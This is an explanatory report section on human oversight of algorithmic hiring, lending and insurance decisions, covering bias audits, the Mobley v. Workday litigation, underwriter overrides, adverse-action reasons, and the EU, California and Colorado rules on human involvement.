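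Separate audits have the opposite weakness, because small numbers make it hard to rule out chance. The usual test divides the difference between the two selection rates by the amount of variation that chance would produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. A difference counts as significant if z is at least 1.96. With 50 applicants in each group and rates of 60% and 40%, z is 2.0. With 40 in each group, the same rates give a z of 1.8, so the difference is not significant. An employer should therefore look at each job separately but also follow jobs of the same kind over several years.

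Missing data weaken any audit of this kind. Only about 40% of pymetrics applicants stated their race, and Bommasani and colleagues left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants did. They expect their figures to understate the problem.

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias and the results are public. The audit must report impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, but need not report them by age or disability. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's guidance also appears to let a vendor merge data from many employers and jobs. A vendor with pymetrics's figures could then publish an overall ratio of 0.90 even though one position in ten showed adverse impact.

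A good ratio in the audit is no evidence that the ranking finds suitable people, because software that picked names at random would score close to 1.0 for every group. An audit of the software's output also doesn't cover whom the recruiter then chose. To learn where a gap between groups arises, an employer has to compare their selection rates after the screening questions, after the ranking cutoff and after the recruiter's choice.

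Many employers may never do an audit, because the law lets them decide whether their tool is covered. Someone who finds no published audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but they do little to deter employers that nobody checks.

### Mobley v. Workday

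In the leading American lawsuit over applicant scoring, Derek Mobley alleges that screening tools made by Workday, a software company, discriminated against applicants by race, age and disability. He argues that Workday acted as an "agent" of the employers that used its tools. The court allowed that claim to proceed in July 2024, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains.

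In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally let applicants jointly pursue an age discrimination claim against Workday. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that she found they had sufficiently alleged a unified policy of using Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". In March 2026 Lin ruled that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, but dismissed some other claims, according to the trade publication HR Dive. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal the ruling on age claims.

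In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its headquarters in the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood note in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that this could expose California-based companies to claims from applicants in other states. The judge also allowed a claim that such tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave, but rejected a new claim by an Asian American plaintiff because the court had not given permission to add it.

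All of these rulings decide which claims can go forward. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

In the newest filings, dated 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to reject class actions on race, sex, age and disability and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored the great majority of those people, and that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject. It adds that 112 employers had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, yet the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from both groups. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

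That last argument is weaker than it looks. In the accounting example, 980 of the 1,000 applicants would be rejected with or without a biased ranking, so individual stories of rejection would sound much the same. A difference would show up in the rates for each group, but these are hard for the plaintiffs to calculate because the data they have received do not include applicants' ages. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that a magistrate judge also ruled in May 2026 that Workday need not hand over the results of its own bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results.

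Workday's point about recruiters is central to oversight. A recruiter who reads an application and rejects it has clearly made a decision, but it is much less clear that the recruiter decided anything about the person ranked 400th, whose application was never opened. Employers could settle many disputes over whether a recruiter made a decision by recording each applicant's score and rank, and whether anyone opened the application.

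Californian regulators have said that existing discrimination law applies fully to automated hiring systems. State legislators were advancing bills on testing and transparency in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026). Mills reports that a Connecticut law has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

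### When many employers use the same tool

Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. When one employer's recruiter overlooks a good applicant, another employer may still hire that person, but if both employers use the same ranking tool, the second application may fail for the same reason as the first.

At pymetrics, 42 classifiers each screened applicants for more than one employer, so some people received an identical score from companies they thought were judging them separately. Different classifiers also used the same game results, which pymetrics kept for 330 days. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. As a rough comparison, if 41.8% of applicants, the pymetrics average, had been rejected independently for each position, only about 3% would have been rejected for all four. Of those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected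 for all ten.

Bommasani and colleagues also analysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, repeated rejection was about as common as chance would predict. The two datasets differ in many ways, including the kinds of job, so the shared software may not explain the whole difference.

Some of the people whom pymetrics rejected repeatedly may simply have applied for the wrong jobs. To test this, pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its classifiers. Each received at least 52 recommendations, so no one was rejected by every classifier. But people do not apply for every job. When the researchers simulated applications only to positions that similar people had applied for, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough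 if the decisions had been independent.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, 2025) reports that language models used to screen applicants favor résumés they wrote themselves. In simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. If most employers chose the same model, applicants who wrote their own résumés would be at a disadvantage almost everywhere.

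Shared tools also have defenders. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine three objections to shared tools and warn against condemning them by a quick analogy with farming, where a single crop is vulnerable to a single disease. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much a hiring market can lose when employers act on shared advice, and finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the market it models. A shared tool is also easier to repair, since one correction reaches every employer that uses it.

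Employers can fill their jobs well even while the same applicants are rejected again and again. No single employer can see this pattern because each knows only its own decisions, but the vendor has the results from all of them. The vendor could list people who have applied to ten positions without being recommended for any, and have someone read a sample of their applications. Bommasani and colleagues propose that government agencies seek access to vendors' data for the same purpose, but warn that their findings may make vendors less willing to share it.

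## Underwriting: overrides, prices and reasons for refusal

A lender has to decide every application, whereas an employer can leave most unread and unanswered. In the United States, a lender also has to tell applicants why it refused them. Software can make most lending decisions without an underwriter, so underwriters directly affect only a minority of applicants. The outcomes for the rest depend on whoever chose the classifier, the cut-off and the prices.

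### From application to offer

The lender described earlier earns 400 on a loan that is repaid and loses 4,000 on a default. It breaks even when the risk of default is 400 ÷ 4,400, or 9.1%, so it should approve applicants below that risk and refuse the others.

Most lenders also charge riskier borrowers more, which moves the cut-off. If this lender charges them an extra 200, it earns 600 on each repaid loan and breaks even at a default rate of 600 ÷ 4,600, or 13%. The true break-even rate is probably lower, because higher payments push some borrowers into default and the safest of them may find a cheaper loan elsewhere.

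Pricing mistakes are harder to notice than wrong refusals. Suppose the classifier predicts an 11% risk for a borrower whose real risk is 5%. The lender approves the loan at the higher price, the borrower repays it, and the lender records the loan as a success. The borrower has paid 200 too much and may never find out.

The lender refers some cases to an underwriter, typically because documents conflict or the score is close to the cut-off. The range of predicted risk worth reviewing depends on how well underwriters can predict default. This is hard because, unlike a radiologist looking for a cancer that is already there, an underwriter has to guess who will lose a job next year. If a review costs 50, and underwriters spot 30% of future defaulters and wrongly refuse 10% of people who would repay, review at the standard price is worthwhile only between 7.3% and 9.8% predicted risk. If they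 could spot 60% of defaulters, the range would be 3.7% to 15.8%.

### Overseeing the policy

Suppose 100,000 people apply and the lender refers 10,000 of them to underwriters, who get 1,500 wrong. Better training that prevents a fifth of those errors improves 300 decisions. A faulty data field that changes the outcome for 1% of the other 90,000 applicants causes 900 wrong decisions. No underwriter will see those cases, so only people who oversee the whole policy can find and fix the fault.

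Their main tool is validation, in which people who did not build the model check whether it works. They examine the reasoning behind it, test it on applicants it was not trained on, and compare its predictions with what borrowers later did. Suppose the lender made 2,000 loans with a predicted risk of 8%. It expected 160 defaults and a profit of 96,000, but 240 borrowers defaulted and it lost 256,000. An underwriter reviewing any one of those files would have seen an ordinary applicant with an acceptable score. A validator would see the problem by comparing predicted and actual defaults across all the loans, but only after the loans had had time to go bad.

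In April 2026 three federal banking agencies issued new guidance on managing model risk. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, summarizes the guidance, which covers model development, validation, monitoring and governance, as well as products bought from vendors. It replaces guidance from 2011 and withdraws the OCC's 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize banks for departing from it.

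The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Excluding fixed rules could matter a great deal in lending. If a bank automatically refuses everyone who has been in their job for less than a year, that rule may cause more refusals than the classifier does, and a bank that validates only its classifier could miss the rule's effect.

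### Overrides in both directions

A high credit score usually means a low risk of default. An underwriter makes a low-side override by approving an applicant who scores below the lender's cut-off, and a high-side override by refusing one who scores above it.

An override can add information the classifier lacked, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job or evidence that a missed payment on file belongs to somebody with the same name. But an underwriter who approves a loan because the applicant has worked at the same company for ten years may be counting that fact twice, since the classifier probably used it already. Overrides based on facts the classifier already had deserve more suspicion, so a useful log would record whether the classifier had access to the fact behind the override, along with the score, the direction of the override, who made it and the reason.

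The lender can test low-side overrides by waiting to see how many of the borrowers default. Suppose underwriters approve 400 people with an average predicted risk of 12%. At that rate, 48 would default and the lender would lose 51,200. If only 28 default, the lender earns 36,800 instead. The underwriters may have chosen well, or the classifier may be overestimating the risk of everyone in that range. Approving a small random sample from the same range would show which explanation is right. If about 12% of the random group default, the underwriters chose well, whereas a rate of about 7% would mean that the cut-off is wrong and the underwriters' choices added nothing.

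High-side overrides leave no repayment record, so the lender has to get repayment data another way. It can approve a small random sample of the loans that underwriters wanted to refuse, excluding cases where it suspects fraud or the applicant plainly can't afford the payments. If it assigns applications to underwriters at random, it can also compare strict underwriters with lenient ones, as described earlier. Reject inference can't replace either check.

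Overrides can also allow favouritism. Suppose 1,000 applicants from each of two groups score just below the cut-off. Underwriters approve 300 from the first group and 150 from the second, with a plausible reason in every file. Of those approved, 33 from the first group (11%) and eight from the second (5%) later default. The second group's lower default rate suggests that underwriters demanded more from its applicants. The gap is barely large enough to rule out chance, and averages can mislead, because the fairest comparison is between the riskiest people approved in each group. The gap is still a good reason to read the files of the second group's rejected applicants.

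### Do people lend better than software?

The most direct evidence comes from *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), which studied a car-loan lender that randomly assigned applications to automated or human underwriting. The automated loans earned about 10% more profit and defaulted less often, and the advantage was larger for complicated loans. The researchers point to limits on how much information a person can process and to conflicts between underwriters' incentives and the lender's interests. Profit measures the benefit to the lender, so the result does not show that the software treated applicants better.

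In *Machine + man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) worked with a financial technology company whose AI recommended how much credit to extend to businesses. They gave a random group of lenders a slider for adjusting the recommendation. Those lenders moved further from the AI's advice, and their lending performed better afterwards.

These two experiments are compatible. In the first, people replaced the software, while in the second they started from its answer and could add what they knew about a customer. Business lenders may also know more about their customers than a car lender learns from an application form. So the second result supports letting underwriters adjust a score when they have their own information about a customer. It gives much less support to having them judge ordinary consumer files from scratch.

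Automation has sometimes narrowed racial gaps in lending. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) examined emergency loans to American small businesses during the pandemic. Black-owned businesses got these loans mainly from automated online lenders, and traditional banks lent more to them after automating their processing. The lenders bore no credit risk on these loans, so the software sped up paperwork and didn't have to predict default.

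Software that predicts risk has a mixed record. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher mortgage rates than equally risky borrowers. For one large class of mortgages, the gap was about as large at online lenders as at other lenders.

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) compared human mortgage decisions with the recommendations of automated systems that do not use race. Those systems were less likely to recommend minority applicants for approval, mostly because these applicants had lower credit scores and larger debts. After adjustment for such risk factors, a gap of one to two percentage points in refusals remained, and risk factors missing from the data explained at least some of it. If this is right, most of the overall gap in refusals comes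 from the factors that the lending policy counts, so even perfect supervision of individual underwriters would close only a small part of it. The people who set the policy are the ones who must decide whether those factors are weighted appropriately.

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) shows how much can depend on those choices. The study used 20,000 applications to an online lender in Southern Europe, and none of its models used sensitive attributes such as ethnicity. Ranking accuracy below is the chance that a model gives a random defaulter a higher risk than a random borrower who repaid. The approval ratio compares a disadvantaged group's approval rate with that of the other applicants.

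| Model | Ranking accuracy | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical formula | 73.4% | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 79.2% | 0.58 |
| With a correction called adversarial debiasing | 76.5% | 0.84 |

The most accurate model had the widest gap. Another correction, which gives some past cases more weight in training, raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered ranking accuracy by 1.1 points. Reviewers reading files one at a time would never have found this option. The study compares the models only with each other, not with the lender's underwriters. American lenders would also need legal advice before using such a correction, because it may be unlawful if it treats applicants differently by race.

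The case for letting underwriters override the classifier is strongest when they have a new fact that can be checked, or when the classifier's data are wrong or out of date. It is weak when they merely feel differently about the same file. A lender could reasonably ask for a second signature on overrides of that kind and let underwriters make the others freely.

### Turning a score into a reason

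With a simple scorecard, the lender can find the reasons for a refusal by subtraction. Each factor earns points. In this invented example, the applicant needs 200 points and has 180.

| Factor | Applicant | Average approved applicant | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit card limits in use | 20 | 55 | 60 |
| Length of credit history | 35 | 50 | 90 |
| Missed payments | 60 | 55 | 60 |
| Debt compared with income | 65 | 60 | 70 |
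| Total | 180 | 220 | 280 |

Compared with the average approved applicant, this person loses the most points on card use (35), followed by credit history (15). When the same model compares the same person with the maximum, credit history comes first (55), followed by card use (40). The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, accepts comparisons with average applicants.

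Now suppose the credit bureau recorded the limit on the applicant's card as 1,000 when it is actually 10,000. The applicant owes 850, so the scorecard treated 85% of the limit as used. If the notice says "high use of credit card limits", the applicant can check the report, find the mistake and have it corrected. Card use then earns 60 points, the total rises to 220, and the lender approves the loan.

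If the notice says only "short credit history", the applicant has nothing to correct, because the history really is short. An underwriter who hears the appeal will probably confirm this and uphold the refusal. The wrong reason has misdirected both people who could have caught the error. Notices normally list several reasons, so card use would still appear second here. In a model with hundreds of inputs, it could easily drop off the list.

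Complex models don't assign each characteristic a fixed number of points to subtract, so many lenders use Shapley values. These add the applicant's characteristics to the calculation in every possible order and average how much each one changes the prediction. Suppose a recent job change alone adds two percentage points to the predicted risk, and so does a short credit history, but the two together add 12. Each is assigned six points, yet removing either one would lower the prediction by ten. Shapley values divide the total fairly, but they are a poor guide to how much an applicant could lower the predicted risk by changing one characteristic.

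FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026), from a non-profit research group, recommends that lenders validate their explanation method for the setting where they use it. One way is to take a sample of refusals, set the factor named in each notice to a typical value and run the model again. If the prediction barely changes, the stated reason was probably wrong. This works less well for factors that move together, such as income and debt, because changing only one can create an applicant who could not exist.

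In a high-side override, an underwriter refuses someone the classifier would have approved. Reasons generated from the model don't explain that refusal, so the notice has to give the underwriter's actual reason. The override log records that reason, so it matters to applicants as well as auditors.

### What American lenders must tell applicants

Two federal laws require these notices. As FinRegLab explains, lenders must give specific, accurate principal reasons for refusing credit or charging a higher rate. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to send its decision. Telling applicants only that they fell short of the required score is not specific enough. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets applicants see and dispute the data behind a decision. When a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the lender must name the company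 that supplied it.

That second duty depends on where the data came from. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that a refused borrower's rights over a rental record vary with how the lender obtained it. The same error in a rent payment record could therefore be easier to trace and dispute at one lender than at another.

More lenders are interested in such records because the records can help people with little credit history. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Alternative Data* (2026), a Federal Reserve System publication, describes two groups who might benefit: adults with no score or very thin credit files, and "invisible primes", who have low scores and short histories but rarely default. It finds that financial data, such as money flowing in and out of a bank account, have shown more promise than data about education or online behaviour. The new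 arrivals in the earlier example are the kind of applicant it describes.

In July 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top bank regulator, said that AI could expand access to credit and that banks should choose their own uses for it (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Bowman*). The Fed was more cautious in November, when it warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending, PYMNTS reports. For example, a gap in employment may reflect illness or maternity leave, so a classifier can penalise applicants for either without receiving data about health or sex. Lenders can check for this by training the classifier with and without the employment record, then comparing its accuracy and its approval rates for each group.

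Whether lenders must act on a gap is now disputed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, which occurs when a policy looks neutral but harms one group more. *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (Volkova, 2026) reports that in August 2026 seven agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged lenders to offer special credit programmes to underserved communities. The Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states disagree with this direction. Their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* states that civil rights laws still forbid unjustified disparate impacts, including in lending, and that federal agencies can't rewrite those laws by memo. Under the guidance, harm is unjustified when a less harmful option was available. A lender in those states might therefore have to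 explain why it didn't use an option like Alcarva's corrected models.

The statutory duty to give reasons remains, but there is now less outside pressure to check that the reasons and the model are sound.

The newest federal document on the subject is the OCC's supervisory framework of 4 November 2026, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which guides examiners who evaluate how banks use AI. Its title is the administration's current term for AI. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that the framework covers credit decisions and distinguishes between a person in the loop and one on the loop. The amount of human involvement may depend on the consequences of a decision, how reversible it is and how many such decisions the bank makes. This approach is sensible, but the framework creates no new requirements. Banks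 will probably pay attention anyway, because they typically follow such guidance closely, according to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026).

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, says the OCC's framework does not address the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026). The group also says the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate kind of risk.

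The first complaint is only partly fair. By Morrison Foerster's account, the framework acknowledges that AI can make an outcome harder to explain and says that banks' legal obligations stay the same, but it doesn't tell examiners to insist on anything. The framework suggests that directors "may" name accountable executives, which is much weaker than saying they are responsible. The third complaint also has some support. The framework says examiners should not require a bank to define a separate appetite for AI risk, yet suggests that the bank's board may set one.

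Better Markets wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Consumers already have a legal right to an explanation. Audits would add more, because applicants have no way to tell when a plausible reason is false.

Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that state agencies, not the OCC, supervise about 79% of American banks, and that in September 2026 the agencies' umbrella group published questions and risk tiers for examiners to use. In the EU, the score itself can count as the regulated decision under the SCHUFA judgment.

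### Insurance

Insurance underwriters decide whether to cover someone and at what price. (Claims handlers judge events that have already happened.) Life insurers traditionally asked applicants for a medical examination and blood tests. Many now use software that draws on questionnaires, prescription records and other data to pick healthy applicants who can skip both.

It takes a long time to learn from deaths whether that software works. If an insurer covers 10,000 people with a yearly death rate of 0.1%, it expects ten deaths a year. A 20% increase in risk would add two, but chance alone can easily move the total by six. Unlike a lender, though, an insurer can examine some of these people now. If software clears 5,000 applicants to skip the tests, the insurer can test a random 250 of them anyway. If ten turn out to belong in a more expensive category, about 200 of the 5,000 probably do,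 although the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 100 to 360. This requires a few blood tests and some delay, and nobody has to go without cover.

Validators of insurance models have to check more than accuracy, because the law bars insurers from pricing on some factors that predict claims. Women live longer than men on average, but since December 2012 insurers in the EU have not been allowed to price new policies by sex. Under the Affordable Care Act, American insurers selling health cover to individuals can vary the price by age, location, family size and tobacco use, but not by health. American life insurers generally can price by health. A validator therefore needs to know which product a model prices before deciding whether an input is acceptable, and also has to look for inputs that act as proxies for forbidden ones. For example, a shopping record that reveals diabetes could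 be acceptable for pricing life insurance but illegal for pricing individual health cover.

US states regulate most insurance underwriting. A 2021 Colorado law prohibits insurers from discriminating unfairly through external consumer data, such as credit information or online behaviour, or through algorithms that use it. In 2023 the state's insurance regulator required life insurers to govern and oversee these systems, and in 2025 it extended the rules to car and health insurers. New York's regulator told insurers in 2024 that they remain responsible for data and models they buy, and cannot rely only on a vendor's assurance that a product doesn't discriminate. An insurer that cannot get enough information from the vendor to test a product may have to stop using it, even if its underwriters are skilled.

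## What the law counts as human involvement

Lawmakers have taken three main approaches to human involvement. The EU's AI Act requires companies to build and run certain systems so that people can oversee them. European data protection law restricts significant decisions in which no person takes part. A new Colorado law applies when software materially influences a decision, even if a person makes it.

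A company can take a system outside the data protection restriction by adding a human reviewer, but a system that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers stays under the AI Act no matter how many people check its output.

### The AI Act: building systems that people can oversee

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts most of its requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider (the company that develops the system) must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and context.

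Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. An employer or lender must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in existing financial law.

Neither article generally requires a person to review every case. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A breast screening programme that lets AI clear some mammograms without a human reading them could therefore comply, if its monitoring and its ability to return to human reading amount to effective oversight.

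Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Reviewers might miss most of the system's mistakes even if the provider supplies a clear screen, a warning about automation bias and an override button. One way to find out whether they do is to use a checklist, then run an experiment if the result is unclear, as Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest.

The four uses enter the Act by different routes.

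| Use | Position under the AI Act | High-risk duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | Exempt from the entry on credit scoring, and payment fraud has no entry of its own | No date |
| Medical imaging | High-risk if the AI is a medical device that needs an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Hiring | High-risk if the AI filters applications or evaluates candidates | 2 December 2027 |
| Underwriting | High-risk for individuals' credit and for life and health insurance, but not for car insurance | 2 December 2027 |

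These dates come from an amendment in force since 27 July 2026. The duties for listed uses such as hiring and credit were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, and some press reports still give that date.

The exemption for financial fraud does not cover welfare benefits. The Act has a separate entry for systems that help public authorities grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, so a model like the one in the Dutch childcare benefits affair would probably be high-risk. A bank's payment-fraud classifier is not high-risk, even though a false alarm can leave a customer without money for days. A lender may have trouble classifying a model that flags both forged documents and likely defaulters, because the fraud exemption can hardly apply to predicting defaults.

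Providers of listed systems can also avoid the Act's requirements for those systems by showing that their system does not materially influence decisions, for example because it only does preparatory work. This exemption is never available for a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as their finances or performance at work. Ranking applicants and scoring borrowers are both profiling, so vendors of these systems can't avoid the requirements by pointing out that a recruiter or an underwriter makes the final decision.

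### Data protection law: decisions with nobody involved

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right applies whether the system uses a fixed rule, a neural network or any other technology.

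A company can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The limits are tighter for sensitive information such as health data. If clearing a mammogram without a human reading it counts as a significant decision, a screening programme would need the woman's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

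The GDPR has no general exemption for fraud tools, but its preamble mentions preventing fraud and tax evasion as purposes for which a law could authorise automated decisions. Without such a law, much depends on how significantly the decision affects the person. Automatically refusing a €20 payment probably doesn't affect someone significantly, but automatically closing their bank account does.

An organization cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a token reviewer. Joint guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data.

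#### The SCHUFA judgment

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how the law applies when one company calculates a score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a loan applicant's score to a bank, which refused the loan. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

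The Court of Justice held that producing the score is an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation it did not have, and the agency that had the explanation would not have to provide it.

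The judgment gives no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A lender could learn more about its reliance by checking what underwriters do when a low score rests on a known mistake than by counting how often its decisions follow the score. That count has the same weakness as the override rate.

In February 2025 the court clarified what companies must explain about automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check, and the court held that the customer was entitled to learn which personal data the system had used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result might be. That would help someone with a wrong credit limit on file much more than a list of the model's inputs.

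#### Reforms, and a similar rule in California

The European Commission proposed amending Article 22 in November 2025 to clarify that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. This would make it harder for applicants to argue that automation is unnecessary when an underwriter could read the file.

The UK has already loosened its version of the rule. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has let companies make most significant decisions automatically, as long as they tell people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter rule still applies to sensitive data. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can specify by regulation which cases meet that standard.

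California's new privacy rules, which start on 1 January 2027, also cover a tool only if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This definition is more precise than the GDPR's but works in the same way. A business that can show that a qualified reviewer is involved no longer has to follow these rules for that tool.

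### Colorado: when the score influences a person

Colorado's law applies to many systems that California's rules leave out. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers software whose output "materially influences" a consequential decision in areas such as employment, lending, insurance and health care. The output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people or by limiting the options. Trivial and clerical uses don't count. The law replaces a broader one from 2024 that never took effect. Zweifel-Keegan points out that the new law, unlike California's rules, has no exemption for small organisations.

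A company must tell people that it uses such a tool, and a public notice near the place where they apply is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it. The person can then ask the company to correct wrong data and have a human review the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The Colorado General Assembly defined meaningful human review in more detail than European legislators did. The reviewer must be trained for the job and have the authority to approve, change or override the decision. They must consider the relevant primary evidence available, such as a résumé, and must not default to the system's output. They also need enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

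#### What the law leaves out

Colorado's law covers hiring most fully of the four uses. It also covers lenders, but a lender need not send a second adverse-action notice if the one required by federal law also meets Colorado's requirements. Insurers that follow the state's 2021 insurance law count as compliant when they underwrite, but not when they hire. Most of the law does not apply to medical devices that the FDA oversees, or to health-care providers in Colorado that are subject to federal health privacy law, except when those providers make employment decisions.

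The definition of a consequential decision excludes fraud prevention and anti-money-laundering controls, but the scope of the exclusion is somewhat unclear. It covers "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention", including identity verification, monitoring and "reporting controls required under state or federal law". A bank would read the last phrase as one example of an exempt activity, while a customer whose account the bank had closed could argue that only legally required controls are exempt. The exclusion also has no exception for benefits, so a contractor that screens benefit claims for fraud could argue that its tool is exempt, even though a wrong flag might leave someone without income.

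#### The presumption about scores

The law lets the state's Attorney General write rules on what "materially influence" means. In August 2026 the office proposed two options in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Under the first, the law would not cover an output if its effect on the decision was only trifling, trivial or incidental. Under the second, the law would not cover an output that was not a substantial factor in the decision, which could happen when other information played a much larger role. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, judged that the second option would make it easier for companies to argue that a tool was not covered.

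*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiting newsletter, quotes the main provisions of the rules the Attorney General adopted on 19 November. The rules presume that a tool's rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person materially influenced a decision if the employer reviewed it before or during that decision. New York City's Local Law 144, by contrast, leaves employers to judge whether their tool is covered.

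The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who made the decision. That evidence can show that the person

- independently reviewed substantial information other than the tool's output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority to conduct their own review;
- had the relevant expertise;
- made a decision that went against the output.

Most of this list resembles the second August option. The last item was in the first option, and neither August list mentioned time. Adding time could matter a great deal in hiring. Even if a recruiter has full authority and years of experience, the employer would struggle to show that 20 seconds per application was enough for an independent review.

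The adopted rules give the example of a hiring manager who studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager simply hires the top name on the list.

The rules also give a company 15 days to answer a request for more information about the tool. It must confirm a request for human review within 10 days and complete the review within 45. AI may not assist in that review.

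#### When the rules apply

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers decisions made from that day. On 3 December 2026, Staney described the rules as adopted but not yet final. Enforcement is also on hold. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law in April 2026, which led to the suspension, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. Staney says the court order lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. It does not repeal the law, so companies would be taking a risk if they ignored it.

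Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties. A company generally gets 60 days to correct a violation before the state sues, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. Applicants cannot sue under this law, but they can still sue for discrimination under existing law. If they do, the court must divide fault between the vendor and the employer, and neither can generally use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other.

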